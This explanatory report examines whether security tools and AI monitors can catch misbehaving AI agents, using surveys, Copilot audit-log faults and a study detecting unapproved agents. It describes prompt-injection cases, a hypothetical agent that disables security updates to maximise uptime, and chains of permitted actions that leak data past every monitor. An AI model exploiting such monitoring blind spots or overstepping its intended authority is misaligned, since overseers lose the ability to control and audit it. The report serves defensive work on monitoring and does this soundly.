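# Can conventional security tools and AI monitors catch misbehaving AI agents in sensitive systems?

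## What can AI agents reach, and what is monitoring meant to catch?

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task over many steps by calling tools such as a shell (a program that runs typed commands), a web browser or a database. An agent can edit files and send messages itself, whereas a chatbot only writes text for its reader to act on. Companies and public bodies now run agents inside their own networks with real credentials, so they need a way to notice when an agent does something it should not.

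Conventional monitoring uses security tools that organisations mostly own already, which engineers designed for human users and ordinary software. An AI monitor is a second AI model that reads the agent's actions, outputs or reasoning and flags or blocks what looks wrong. There are doubts about both. For conventional monitoring, the Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), a brief from an industry body for frontier AI safety and security, warns that "strategies designed around human-initiated actions may prove insufficient" once agents run long workflows with several sub-agents. Judging either kind of monitoring requires knowing how an agent works, whose permissions it uses, and what sort of event the monitoring is meant to catch.

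### How an agent works

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026), written by an OpenAI employee, describes how the company's coding agent, Codex, works. A program sends the model a prompt containing standing instructions, a list of available tools and the user's request. The model then either writes a final message to the user or requests a tool call, such as a command that lists the files in a folder. If it requests a tool call, the program runs the call, appends the output to the prompt and sends the extended prompt back to the model. This loop repeats until the model writes a final message, which can take hundreds of tool calls for a single user request.

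The program around the model is called the harness. The model only produces text, and its requests become actions when the harness carries them out, which is why the Frontier Model Forum calls the harness a natural control point for logging and enforcement. The harness doesn't control everything that follows, though. Codex runs its own shell tool in a sandbox (a confined area with limited access to files and the network), but Bolin notes that tools from outside suppliers aren't covered by that sandbox and have to enforce their own limits.

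The loop also puts whatever a tool returns, whether a web page, an email or an error message, into the same prompt as the instructions, which matters for attacks. Codex labels each item with a role that indicates how much weight it should carry, but the model still reads instructions and tool output as one long text.

### Whose permissions an agent uses

To do anything useful in an organisation, an agent has to prove to other systems that it is allowed to access them. It usually does this in one of three ways.

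With a *delegated login*, a user signs in and allows the agent to use certain services on her behalf. Under OAuth, the usual standard, the service issues a token, which is a string that the agent presents instead of the user's password. The token covers a stated range of actions. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South et al., 2025), a paper for the OpenID Foundation, which maintains login standards, judges that this works well inside one company while the user is present. It expresses less confidence about agents that work for hours after the user has left, or that cross from one organisation's systems into another's.

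A *service account* belongs to a program instead of a person and has its own permissions, so it suits an agent that runs overnight with nobody logged in. An *API key* is a cruder credential, a fixed string that gives whoever holds it access to a service, often for a long time. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with its American, British, Canadian and New Zealand counterparts, warns that attackers can steal such secrets when organisations leave them unchanged, share them among several agents or protect them poorly.

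The login an agent uses determines whose name goes into the log. South and colleagues report that when an agent uses a delegated login, the receiving system often records the action as if the user had performed it. *AI Identity* (2026), a survey of standards and gaps, attributes part of the problem to OAuth itself, because engineers who apply it to agents without modification end up either letting the agent replay the user's token or giving it a broad, static key. In both cases, nobody can reconstruct afterwards who did what.

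*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) describes a better arrangement, in which an outside service can verify that it is dealing with an AI agent, that the agent acts for a particular person, and that it has permission for the action. The token used for this can name both the person and the agent. This is not yet common practice. In February 2026, Booth, Fisher and colleagues were still asking the public how an organisation should identify an agent and tie its actions back to a human's authorisation, in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology.

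### One expense claim, system by system

*Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026), from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, describes a routine example. An employee returns from a business trip and asks an agent to submit her receipts. The agent transcribes each photo, picks out the amount and the vendor, assigns a category and files the claim. The expense system flags a hotel charge because it exceeds the nightly cap. The agent doesn't know the cap, so it asks permission to look up the expense policy on the company's shared drive, reads the policy and continues.

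In a typical office, that chore would touch at least these systems:

- the employee's laptop, where the agent runs and opens the photos;
- the AI company's servers, if the model runs remotely, since the receipts and every later tool result travel there inside the prompt;
- the company's sign-in service, which vouches for the employee to everything else;
- the expense system, which accepts most of the claims and flags the hotel;
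- the shared drive, which holds the expense policy along with a great many other documents;
- the employee's calendar or mailbox, if the agent checks the dates of the trip or writes to her manager.

An agent working for an employee may need only one document from a shared drive, but its token may well open every document that employee can read. The Australian Signals Directorate gives two examples of agents designed with too much access: a calendar bot that can read everybody's meetings when it needs only the requesting user's, and an email assistant that can write to any inbox. Booth and colleagues expect everyday office agents to need access to several data sources at once. They also list agents that deploy software and agents that analyse security information, and rate the latter as higher risk because the data is so sensitive.

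*Sensitive data* is information whose disclosure, alteration or loss would harm a person or an organisation, such as bank details, medical records or unpublished accounts. An agent also accumulates sensitive data of its own. The Australian Signals Directorate mentions users' prompts, company documents that the agent can search, and the keys to its tools. *Critical infrastructure* means services whose failure would endanger lives, security or the economy, such as electricity, water, hospitals and payments. *Operational technology*, or OT, means computers that control physical processes, such as pumps, turbines and switches. Critical infrastructure and OT only partly overlap. A power company's billing database is part of critical infrastructure but controls no machinery, while the oven controller in an industrial bakery is OT that a country could do without for a week.

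The Australian guidance says that agents increasingly operate in critical infrastructure and defence. It also advises organisations to use agents only for low-risk tasks that involve nothing sensitive. Taken literally, this would rule out quite ordinary work, because a folder of receipts, for example, can easily contain a card number.

### What the conventional tools record

Four families of security product do most of the conventional watching, and each would catch a different part of the expense claim.

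*Endpoint detection and response* (EDR) uses sensors installed on individual machines to monitor processes, files and network connections. On the employee's laptop, it would record that the agent's program started, opened a dozen image files and connected to the AI company's servers. It records nothing on machines without a sensor.

*Security information and event management* (SIEM) gathers logs from many sources into one place and raises an alert when they match a rule. Here the sign-in, the claims and the download from the shared drive would appear side by side if each system sends its logs.

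*User and entity behaviour analytics* (UEBA) learns each account's usual behaviour, such as its active hours and download volume, and scores departures from it. If the employee's account opened the policy folder for the first time, the score would rise a little.

*Data loss prevention* (DLP) checks outgoing data and blocks anything that carries a label such as "confidential" or has a recognisable form, such as a card number. A filter that can read images can also block a photographed receipt that shows a card number.

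These products use two methods of detection. *Signature detection* compares activity with a library of patterns from known attacks, such as a sequence of bytes from a piece of malware or a series of commands that intruders have used before. It is dependable for attacks in the library but misses others, and there is always a delay between the discovery of a new attack and the arrival of its signature. *Anomaly detection* builds a baseline, a record of normal behaviour, and flags whatever departs from it. This can reveal an attack that nobody has seen before, but it also flags legitimate activity that happens to be new. UEBA relies entirely on anomaly detection, DLP relies mostly on recognisable patterns, and SIEM and EDR products commonly combine the two methods.

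One method flags activity that resembles past attacks, and the other flags rare activity. Neither tests for harm, so both can miss harmful activity and flag harmless activity.

Suppose the employee has let a year of receipts pile up and asks her agent to file them on a Sunday night. Her account normally files two claims a month, so filing 140 in ten minutes is a glaring anomaly, even though nothing is wrong.

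The Australian Signals Directorate describes the opposite case in an invented but plausible scenario. An organisation gives a procurement agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews those permissions only once, at the start. An attacker later takes over a minor tool in the agent's workflow and uses it to alter contracts and approve payments. No alert goes off, and the logs look legitimate because a trusted agent executed every step. Security engineers call this a confused deputy problem, in which a party with few powers gets a more powerful one to act for it.

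### Four events that a monitor might need to catch

"Misbehaviour" covers several quite different things, and a monitor that is good at one may be useless for another.

The mildest kind of misbehavior is an honest mistake. The agent tries to do what the user asked but gets it wrong, perhaps by entering a receipt in yen as if the amount were in dollars. The log shows a valid login and a correctly completed form. An accounts clerk is more likely to catch the error than any security product, because a $1,800 lunch looks strange. Developers try to reduce such errors by training models to stop and ask, and Anthropic reports that Claude checks in about twice as often on complex tasks as on simple ones. This is the company's own figure, and it measures how often the model asks, not how many mistakes get through when it doesn't ask.

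*Prompt injection* is an attack in which someone writes text that functions as an instruction, and the agent follows it. The Frontier Model Forum distinguishes a direct form, in which the user types the malicious text, from an indirect form, in which the agent reads it in a web page, document or tool output. In Anthropic's example, an agent searching a mailbox reads an email containing an instruction to forward recent messages to an outside address. The attack is possible because the user's instructions and text from strangers share the same prompt, and the model has no sure way to tell them apart. Anthropic trains its models to recognise such text and monitors live traffic for it, but says that these defences together are no guarantee.

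How much damage an injection does depends on what the agent can reach. The Frontier Model Forum reports a rule of thumb, which some practitioners call the "lethal trifecta", that the danger rises sharply when one agent has access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate externally. An expense agent with a mailbox has all three. Removing one blocks the data theft but makes the agent less useful. The theft is hard for a monitor to spot because a mail agent routinely reads and forwards mail. Delay can also make detection harder. Some agents keep a memory between tasks, so a planted instruction may take effect long after the agent read it, during a task with no visible connection to the original text.

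An agent can also exceed its authority without an attacker or a misunderstood instruction. The Australian Signals Directorate describes a hypothetical agent told to maximise a system's uptime. The agent disables security updates because they require restarts, which meets its goal but makes the system less secure. The software gives the agent permission to change update settings, so access controls would not block this. But the agent lacks the authority, because the people in charge did not mean it to disable the updates. To catch the change, a monitor would have to be told, or infer, that nobody meant to authorise it.

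Some agents run without the organisation's approval. An employee might install one on her laptop to save time, or a developer might connect one to a company service for a test and forget about it. Some technical arrangements make this easy. South and colleagues describe a registration method in the Model Context Protocol, a widely used standard for connecting models to tools, that let any program register itself and obtain credentials without any link to an accountable person. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends keeping a registry of approved agents, regularly comparing it with the agents actually running, and refusing any agent or key that is not in it. This should work against an agent that presents its own identity, but it probably would not stop one that uses an employee's login, because the receiving system cannot tell that agent from the employee. An unapproved agent may also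 do its work well, so the organisation needs to detect that it exists, which an alarm tuned to harmful actions would miss.

### How to score a monitor

Three measures describe how well a monitor performs. The *detection rate* is the share of harmful events it flags. The *false-positive rate* is the share of harmless events it flags. *Precision* is the share of its alerts that concern harmful events.

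Detection rate, false-positive rate and precision are easy to confuse. In an invented example, an organisation's agents perform 1,000 actions in a week, of which 10 are harmful. The monitor raises 28 alerts, 8 of them for harmful actions. Its detection rate is 8 out of 10 harmful actions, or 80%. Its false-positive rate is 20 out of 990 harmless actions, or about 2%. Its precision is 8 out of 28 alerts, or about 29%. A vendor could truthfully advertise the first two figures even though most of the alerts an analyst had to read would be false alarms.

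All three measures assume someone has already sorted the events into harmful and harmless. This is usually feasible for malware. For the agent that switched off the updates, the classification depends on what its owners would have said if asked, which no log records.

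## Is agents' access growing faster than organisations' ability to watch it?

Paul Bingham, a former FBI special agent who now heads the technology school at Western Governors University, argues that most corporate security teams would not notice in time if an AI agent started doing something dangerous. According to Inc. Russia, he says companies let agents into internal systems without knowing what the agents' normal work looks like, and employees may hand over credentials before the security team has decided what the agents may do.

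If he is right, access has been growing faster than monitoring. Testing that properly would mean measuring how much agents can reach and how much of their activity is monitored, in the same organisations at different dates. Nobody appears to have published such a study. The closest is the repeated survey behind *Enterprises Have Learned to Deploy AI Agents* (2026) from Gravitee, which sells software for managing agents. In the survey, the number of agents rose steeply during 2026, while the share that organisations monitor barely changed.

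### What agents can reach

Many large companies have moved past trials of AI agents. In *65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope*, Mascellino (2026) reports on a survey of 202 technology and security leaders that the research firm Enterprise Management Associates (EMA) ran for Cequence, a security vendor. Of these leaders, 46% said their organisations were already scaling agents across several departments and live workflows. TechInformed notes that EMA surveyed only organisations with at least 1,000 employees that were deploying or evaluating agents, so the figure does not apply to all companies.

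What agents are allowed to change matters more than how many companies have them. Netskope (2026), another security vendor, reports that 53% of organisations give agents write access (the ability to alter things as well as read them) to collaboration tools, 40% to email, 25% to code repositories and 8% to identity providers, which handle sign-in. Write access to identity providers is the least common but probably the most serious, since every other system relies on them. Help Net Security's *40% of organizations struggle to retrace AI agents’ actions* (2026) covers a Palo Alto Networks survey in which nearly three-quarters of organisations let agents modify code, the automated pipeline that releases it, or production systems.

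Human approval is also becoming less of a constraint on agents. *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (Zorz, 2026) reports that 70% of organisations let agents act without human sign-off, while 49% can audit every action an agent takes.

Exposure can grow without any new permission when an agent works alone for longer. Zack Korman, who runs the AI security firm Embroidery, argues in ITPro's *After recent hacks, enterprises need to gain control of their own AI* that the risk rises dramatically when a developer sets a long, difficult task and walks away. Somebody chatting back and forth with a model would probably notice if it went badly wrong, he says. The agent's token is the same in both cases, but an agent left alone takes more steps before anybody looks.

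### The Cloud Security Alliance survey

Alongside Bingham's warning, Inc. Russia first cites a survey by the Cloud Security Alliance, a not-for-profit association for the security industry, reported in *Identity and Access Gaps in the Age of Autonomous AI* (Baron, 2026). The Alliance ran the survey online in January 2026 and received 228 responses from IT and security professionals. Aembit, which sells software for controlling what agents can access, paid for the survey and wrote the questionnaire with the Alliance's analysts.

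Three results have travelled widely, and all are softer in the original than in most retellings.

- *68% cannot tell agents from people.* In fact 32% said they could distinguish the two "very clearly", and the 68% are everybody else. That presumably includes organisations that can usually tell but not always. In the same survey, 69% agreed that they could trace an agent's actions back to the context or person that set them off.
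- *74% say agents often get more access than they need.* Of these, 53% agreed "somewhat" and 21% "strongly".
- *79% say agents create new access routes that are hard to monitor.* Here 51% agreed somewhat and 28% strongly.

The second and third results record whether people agreed with a general statement about agents. Nobody compared an agent's actual permissions with its task. People also tend to agree with survey statements regardless of their content, which would push both numbers up.

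Headlines stated the first result more strongly as it spread. Cloud Security Alliance's own press release, *More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human* (2026), omits the word "very" from its headline. ITPro's later *Over two-thirds of workers can’t identify actions taken by AI agents* also omits "clearly" and refers to workers instead of organisations.

A third of respondents did not know how often their organisation replaces the credentials its agents use, and Baron reports that another 9% said it rarely or never does. This less well-known result may be better evidence, because the question concerns a fact about respondents' own systems and security staff have little reason to pretend not to know.

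### How fast can an organisation cut an agent off?

*The agent security gap* describes a June 2026 survey by VentureBeat, a technology news outlet, of 107 organisations with more than 100 employees. In it, 54% reported an agent security incident or near-miss: 18% had a confirmed incident and 36% had caught a problem before it did harm. In another VentureBeat survey, of 102 specialists, the total was 46%, with 6% reporting confirmed incidents and 40% near-misses, according to Inc. Russia.

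The totals are a poor measure of failed monitoring because they include near-misses, which somebody noticed. Confirmed incidents are a better measure, but the two surveys differ by a factor of three, with roughly 19 organisations in one and 6 in the other. Both asked about the previous twelve months. If those periods overlap much, a real fall of that size is hard to believe, and different respondents more likely explain the difference.

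One in five of the 102 survey respondents said they had no automatic tool for detecting unauthorised actions by agents. Among organisations that give each agent its own identity, 60% could cancel an agent's access within minutes, compared with 33% of those whose agents share credentials. The researchers say the second group is slower because staff must first work out which keys and accounts a particular agent uses.

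Other surveys give very different speeds:

- Okta's *Global CISO Insights 2026* (2026) puts the share of companies that can revoke a rogue agent's access within minutes at 26%.
- Gravitee puts the share that can do so within an hour at 6%.
- Mascellino reports that 32.2% of EMA's respondents could detect and contain an out-of-scope action within minutes, while 54.5% needed hours and manual work.
- Help Net Security gives an average of 2.5 days, though for compromised developer credentials, keys and pipeline secrets in general.

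The Okta and Gravitee figures cannot both describe the same population. Any company that can cut off an agent in minutes can also do it within an hour, so the share that can do it within an hour should be at least as large as the share that can do it in minutes. Respondents may have measured the time from different moments, perhaps from the agent's misbehaviour in one survey and from the decision to act in the other. It seems safe to conclude that many organisations would be slow, but none of these surveys can establish how many.

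### Why the surveys disagree

Incident rates vary even more than revocation times. In an earlier wave of its survey, Gravitee (2026) found that 88% of firms had "experienced or suspected" incidents. Cloud Security Alliance (2026) found a rate of 65% in a survey commissioned by Token Security, separate from the one discussed above. That survey sampled 418 IT and security professionals, according to The Paypers' *CSA survey finds that 82% of enterprises have unknown AI agents*.

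| Survey | Run for | Responses | What counted, over a year | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gravitee, earlier wave | Gravitee | 750 | Security or privacy incident, experienced or suspected | 88% |
| Cloud Security Alliance, January 2026 | Token Security | 418 | Agent-related incident | 65% |
| Gravitee, October 2026 | Gravitee | 900 | Agent-related security or privacy incident | 52% |
| VentureBeat, June 2026 | VentureBeat | 107 | Confirmed incident | 18% |
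| VentureBeat, via Inc. Russia | VentureBeat | 102 | Confirmed incident | 6% |

Much of the spread comes from the wording, because people can suspect an incident without investigating it, but someone has to investigate to confirm one. Gravitee's two figures, 88% and then 52%, don't show a fall in incidents, since the first included suspected incidents and the later description doesn't mention them.

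The results also depend on who chose to respond. VentureBeat says its sample is self-selected and not a probability sample, which means that organisations did not have a known chance of being included. People who recently had a scare may be more likely to respond, or enthusiasts who run more agents than most may be. Without a random sample from a list of all organisations, nobody can tell which way the bias runs, and more responses would not remove it.

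Aembit, Cequence, Gravitee, Netskope, Okta and Palo Alto Networks sponsored these surveys, and all sell products that readers worried by the results might buy. That doesn't make their numbers false, but it does influence which questions they ask, so a survey that an identity vendor helps to write will tend to find identity problems. VentureBeat is the exception because it isn't a security vendor, but its samples are the smallest.

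The main problem with these answers is that most of them measure confidence. In EMA's survey, 94% were at least somewhat confident that their agents held no more access than necessary, yet only 32.7% gave agents the minimum access for the task, according to Mascellino. In the Token Security survey, 68% were confident that they could monitor their agents, while Cloud Security Alliance found that 82% of organisations had agents they hadn't known about. Confidence can also fall when reported controls hardly change, as it did among Gravitee's respondents. The share who felt "very prepared" for an agent incident fell from 47% to 29% between April and October 2026.

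Even if organisations answer survey questions about logging accurately, their answers don't show whether they would catch a misbehaving agent. Korman told ITPro after the summer's incidents at AI companies that "OpenAI had all the logs but still didn't catch any of this". He proposes judging organisations by whether they would actually catch the misbehaviour. None of these surveys tested that, which would mean staging harmful actions by agents and counting how many the security team noticed.

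### The only usable trend

Gravitee surveyed 900 senior technology leaders in the United States and Britain in October 2026 and compared their answers with those from April. The share of organisations running more than 150 agents rose from 7% to 16%, while the share of agents that organisations monitor and secure rose from 56% to 57%. Gravitee put the unmonitored share at 47% in the earlier wave, so the monitored share was probably about 53% then.

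Gravitee's numbers suggest that monitoring is growing about as fast as the number of agents, rather than more slowly, as Gravitee concludes. If organisations monitor a constant share of a growing fleet, their monitoring must be growing too. But the number of unmonitored agents also keeps rising, and whoever is responsible for those agents will care more about that number than the percentage. For example, an organisation that goes from 100 agents to 200 while its monitored share moves from 56% to 57% goes from 44 unmonitored agents to 86.

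Even this evidence is weak, because the number of agents is only a rough measure of access. A company could double its number of agents and give each one less access. Gravitee also doesn't say that the same organisations answered both times, or specify what "monitored" agents are monitored by. Zeltser (2026), in *My Favorite Findings From the AI Security Decisions Report*, reports that over 300 security professionals most often secured AI with general-purpose tools and processes they already had, and used AI-specific products least.

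VentureBeat has also repeated its questions, but its samples are too small to show a trend. Claw Times reports that, in VentureBeat's figures, monitoring fell to 24% of security budgets in February 2026 and was back to 45% in March. OODA Loop's *Most enterprises can’t stop stage-three AI agent threats, VentureBeat survey finds* gives a total of 108 organisations across all three waves, or about 36 in each. In samples that small, a handful of unusual respondents could produce most of that swing. An independent audit of the same organisations over time would be much better evidence than another wave of either survey, but no such audit seems to exist.

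### Restricting access instead

Organisations can also narrow the gap by giving agents less access, and some reportedly are. A bank that removes an agent's ability to send payments, for example, no longer has to pick out the agent's bad payments from the good ones. According to Inc. Russia, Reuters has reported that American banks are tightening limits on autonomous agents after incidents in which AI models got out of test environments. Inc. Russia names no bank or specific limit, so it is unclear how far the practice has spread.

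Gravitee rates financial firms' controls as the strongest of the six sectors in its survey, yet these firms also reported the most incidents, at 66%. Their controls may not work very well, but it is equally possible that firms with better controls find more of what goes wrong. If the second explanation is right, a low incident rate in another sector would not be reassuring. Government bodies, for instance, have the largest fleets of agents in the survey, and only 8.8% of them can fully reconstruct what an agent did.

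Full autonomy is still unusual. In the Token Security survey, as The Paypers reports, 13% of organisations let agents run entirely on their own. Another 53% allow it for low-risk tasks and require human review for the rest, and 24% keep a person involved in most tasks. But only 11% automatically block an action when an agent goes beyond its defined scope, while 38% require human approval and 24% require a log entry.

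About 30% of agent pilots in EMA's survey were on indefinite hold or had formally ended, and security worries were a major factor in nearly half of those cases. Mascellino reports that many of these pilots had received credentials and access to production systems, which nobody removed after the pilots stopped.

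## Why do security tools built for people and programs misread agents?

An agent pilot that ended in March may still have a working login in October. If something starts using that login, most security products will accept the activity because the credential is still valid. Conventional monitoring assumes that a valid login means legitimate use, that each account has steady habits, that odd hours and large volumes are suspicious, that sensitive data carries a label or has a recognisable form, and that harm is visible in a single event. These assumptions worked fairly well for employees, who have routines, and for ordinary programs, which repeat the same tasks. They fit agents badly because an agent does varied work at a program's speed with a person's permissions.

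### A valid login proves less than it used to

Because passwords can be stolen, sign-in systems also check whether the laptop is familiar, whether the city is plausible and whether the user has confirmed the login on her phone. When an employee's agent works on her laptop in her session, all of these checks pass. They would also pass if the agent had read a malicious email and begun following its instructions, because this kind of attack, called prompt injection, changes what the agent does after the login but not the account, device or location.

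Products that monitor behaviour after the login also struggle with agents. *Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, 2026), a study of unapproved agents on Windows computers, points out that vendors train and tune these products on malicious behaviour. But an agent mostly does what its user asked, with rights the user really has. The organisation wants to know whether anybody approved the agent, and a list of processes and connections doesn't show that.

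### Steady habits, odd hours and large volumes

User and entity behaviour analytics (UEBA) needs a baseline for each account. An accountant's work changes slowly and a backup script copies the same folders every night, so both are easy to learn. An agent's activity depends on what it is asked to do. The same account may file expenses on Monday, compare insurance quotes on Tuesday and reorganise a customer database on Wednesday, using different systems each time. A model update or a newly connected tool can also change how the agent works overnight, even though its job is the same. With a narrow baseline, the software will raise an alert for every new kind of task, but with a broad one it will miss a good deal of misuse. Nobody appears to have published measurements of how stable agents' baselines are in practice, so this argument is theoretical and the size of the problem is unknown.

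The difficulty predates agents. In *Outside the Closed World* (2010), Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson asked why machine learning worked so well for product recommendations and spam filtering but was rarely used in practice for intrusion detection, which means detecting break-ins from network traffic. Part of their answer was that learning algorithms are better at recognising things similar to their training examples than at spotting things unlike any of them. A spam filter learns from many examples of both spam and legitimate mail, but an anomaly detector learns mainly from normal traffic, so it needs a nearly complete picture of what is normal. Sommer and Paxson thought this was rarely achievable because traffic varies enormously, even within one network and over short periods. They also warned that someone still has to work out whether a rare connection is hostile. They advised choosing a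 narrow, well-understood target for detection.

They were writing about networks, and their argument may not carry over to agents. Still, an agent that accepts any request in plain English looks like a harder case than the ones they considered.

Timing and volume are also weaker clues for agents, as the employee's Sunday-night batch of expense claims showed. A scheduled agent may work at 3 a.m. every night and read more documents in an hour than its owner reads in a month. A security team will soon tire of the alerts and either raise the account's alert threshold or exempt the account. If the agent uses its owner's login, the exemption also covers her, and a thief with her password can then download files at 3 a.m. without standing out. An agent can also do serious harm with one short email during working hours, when neither the timing nor the volume would look unusual.

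TechRadar's *Why self-running agents are creating the biggest security crisis of 2026*, an opinion piece by a manager at the security vendor ExtraHop, proposes learning what is normal for each agent separately. If an agent usually reads a database to write a report and then tries to transfer a file to an outside address, the security team should investigate. This is plausible for an agent with one job, but a general office assistant's tasks vary, so the transfer may be part of its assigned work.

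### Labels and recognisable forms

A data loss prevention (DLP) filter can recognise a card number by its format. A plan to close a factory has no such format, so organisations attach labels to files. But the label is attached only to the file, and agents constantly produce new text. If an agent summarises the closure plan in a chat reply, the summary contains the confidential information but may have no label unless the software copies it from the file. Employees can also paraphrase confidential documents, but paraphrasing is a large part of an agent's job.

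Labels also protect a file only if every program that handles it enforces them. Organisations can set a DLP policy that keeps Microsoft 365 Copilot, the AI assistant in Microsoft's office software, from processing emails and documents labelled confidential. According to Office 365 for IT Pros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026), a coding error let Copilot Chat draw on labelled emails in users' Sent Items and Drafts folders anyway. Other folders didn't appear to be affected. Customers first reported the problem on 21 January 2026, Microsoft's advisory is dated 3 February, and a fix was rolling out by 10 February.

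Microsoft played down the harm in a statement added to The Stack's *28 days later copilot is probably not ingesting confidential email anymore*, saying that users had written the emails themselves and that nobody gained access to information they weren't already authorised to see. If so, this was hardly a leak in the usual sense. But the policy still failed for some weeks, because it is meant to keep labelled material away from the AI even when the user is allowed to read it.

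How people found out is perhaps more worrying than the fault. A specialist in this software who writes for Office 365 for IT Pros runs an affected system, but learned of the problem from a reader's comment. A filter raises no alert when it wrongly lets something through, so an administrator can't easily tell a broken filter from a week with nothing to block unless she regularly tests it with a labelled message of her own.

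### Five permitted steps

Suppose a purchasing clerk at a furniture maker asks her agent to check whether the latest invoice from a foam supplier matches the order, and to reply to the supplier. The agent does the following:

1. It opens the invoice in the clerk's mailbox.
2. It looks up the order in the purchasing system.
3. It opens a folder of contracts with other foam suppliers.
4. It writes a short note comparing their prices.
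5. It emails the supplier to confirm the invoice, and includes the note.

The supplier now has its rivals' prices. Yet the clerk is allowed to do all of this, and she does most of it in an ordinary week. The endpoint sensor on her laptop records a familiar program making familiar connections. The central log (SIEM) shows a valid login, two lookups and an email. Nothing here would raise her UEBA score, since she often reads contracts and writes to this supplier daily. The DLP filter finds no label on the note, because the agent has just written it, and the filter can't distinguish a price per cubic metre from any other number.

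The log would be identical whether the agent followed an instruction that somebody planted in the invoice or decided that a price comparison would be helpful.

The five steps would also be identical if nothing had gone wrong. Suppose the clerk had asked the agent to confirm the invoice and tell the supplier which prices it had to beat next year. Some buyers negotiate this way. The same steps would then be what she wanted, so nobody can judge them without comparing them with the task.

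*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) describes this as harm that comes from a combination of authorised actions rather than any single one. An agent with long-term memory could also spread those actions over time, writing the price note in May and sending it in June. Chu reviewed 116 papers and found no benchmark that tests such slow attacks, so researchers have little idea how well any defence would work against them.

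A security team could write a SIEM rule that links the steps, for example by raising an alert when somebody opens the contracts folder and then emails an outside address. The rule would catch this case, but it would also flag every buyer who checks a contract before writing to a supplier, which is much of a purchasing department's work. To tell this case from routine work, the rule would need the clerk's original request.

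### What the logs leave out

That request is often missing from the log, sometimes on purpose. *Getting Started With Copilot Log Analysis for Security in Microsoft 365*, a guide from the SIEM vendor Splunk, gives two reasons for keeping such content out of Copilot's general audit log. Administrators could otherwise read their colleagues' private exchanges, and an attacker who took over an administrator's account could harvest company secrets from the log. Both reasons are good, because a log detailed enough to judge an agent by would be among the company's most sensitive databases.

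As a compromise, Microsoft keeps the exchange between user and Copilot in a separate compliance record. An investigator with the right permissions can retrieve it later, but a SIEM that collects only the audit events cannot compare the agent's actions with that exchange.

When a log records an agent's actions under an employee's name, it misleads investigators and causes UEBA to learn a baseline that mixes her behavior with the agent's. Similarly, if five agents share one API key, the software builds a single profile that describes none of them, and an agent that starts behaving strangely may still fall within the range of their combined behavior.

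Copilot's audit log does better at separating the agent's actions from the user's. According to Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You*, when Copilot opens a file for someone, the log records a Copilot interaction instead of an ordinary file access by that person. Analysts need to search for both, because a search for file accesses alone would miss everything that Copilot opened.

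Some actions never reach the central log. Many agents use the Model Context Protocol, and Canale and Soulis explain that an agent can start a tool server on the laptop it runs on and exchange messages with that server directly. Those messages stay on the laptop, so equipment that monitors the company network can't record them. If the agent runs entirely in a provider's cloud, the laptop has no trace of its work, so the organisation depends on whatever records the provider supplies.

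Vendors can be slow to add those records. Microsoft (2025) announced in October that its unified audit log would begin to include administrators' changes to Copilot agents, such as deploying one or altering its settings. Before that change, companies that relied on the log could not tell from it who had set up an agent or with what options.

A log can also be incomplete without its owner realising. On 4 July 2025, Zack Korman, then at the security-training company Pistachio, was testing a feature that relied on Copilot's audit entries when he noticed that some were wrong. Copilot had read a file and reported its contents, but the log did not show that it had opened the file. Published accounts differ on what was missing. Pistachio describes the log as empty, while heise online's *AI assistant* describes an empty entry. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* (2025)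 reports that an audit event existed but lacked the name of the file. If that is right, an investigator could have learned that an employee had used Copilot but not which document Copilot had read.

Korman reported the fault immediately. On 2 August, Microsoft told him that it would release a full fix on 17 August. It rated the fault "important", one level below "critical", and told him on 14 August that it didn't plan to inform customers. When Office 365 for IT Pros tested Copilot after the fix, the audit record listed the files correctly. Korman also learned that Michael Bargury, chief technology officer of the security firm Zenity, had disclosed the same problem a year earlier, so it had probably existed for at least that long.

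Pistachio sells security products, and most of the account of Microsoft's conduct comes from Korman. He argues that because he found the fault by accident, any Copilot customer's log from before 18 August may have gaps. This seems reasonable, although nobody outside Microsoft can count them. The gaps matter for monitoring even if no one exploited them, because a rule that raises an alert when someone opens the payroll file cannot work on an entry with no file name.

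### Can behaviour alone reveal an agent?

Since names and logs are unreliable, an organisation might try to recognise agents by what they do. A typical agent keeps a connection open to an AI provider and, between messages, runs commands in a shell. This pattern looks distinctive, and in November 2026 Canale and Soulis used a single Windows laptop to test whether it is.

The researchers wrote 12 synthetic agents. A typical one contacted a real AI service every few seconds with an invalid key, so no model answered, and sent harmless commands to a shell. They also ran nine harmless programs. Three, which they call *behavioural twins*, were copies of the agent scripts that contacted an ordinary service, such as a public library of software packages, instead of an AI provider. Five carried out routine developer chores, and the ninth tested a weakness in the researchers' own detector. The researchers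 ran the whole set five times and counted a program as detected if a method flagged it in most runs.

The researchers compared four detection methods. One looked only for the names of known AI products. Two were behavioural rules that flagged a program if it had an encrypted connection to the outside and had started a shell. The stricter rule applied only to interpreters, which are programs that run scripts, while the broader rule applied to any program. The fourth method was the researchers' own tool, Agent Detector, which combines a program's behaviour with the identity of the service it contacts and traces such as configuration files.

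| Method | Agents detected, of 12 | Harmless programs flagged, of 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Product names only | 0 | 0 |
| Behaviour, interpreters only | 9 | 4 |
| Behaviour, any program | 10 | 4 |
| Agent Detector | 12 | 0 |

Both behavioural rules flagged all three twins, which gives them a precision of roughly 70%. If an agent and its twin behave identically, including in the processes they start and the number and timing of their connections, any detector that uses only behaviour must flag both or neither. The rules could therefore hardly have avoided flagging the twins. Canale and Soulis rightly call this point trivial, but it means that no amount of tuning would help such a detector tell an agent from an exact twin.

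The researchers built the twins themselves, though, so the twins are weak evidence of how often the problem arises. The fourth false alarm is better evidence because it came from npm install, a command developers commonly use to fetch JavaScript packages, which downloads files and runs shell commands. On the laptop, the broader rule also flagged the VS Code editor and Windows Explorer, along with a real coding agent. A developer's ordinary software resembles an agent closely enough that a simple rule can flag it by mistake.

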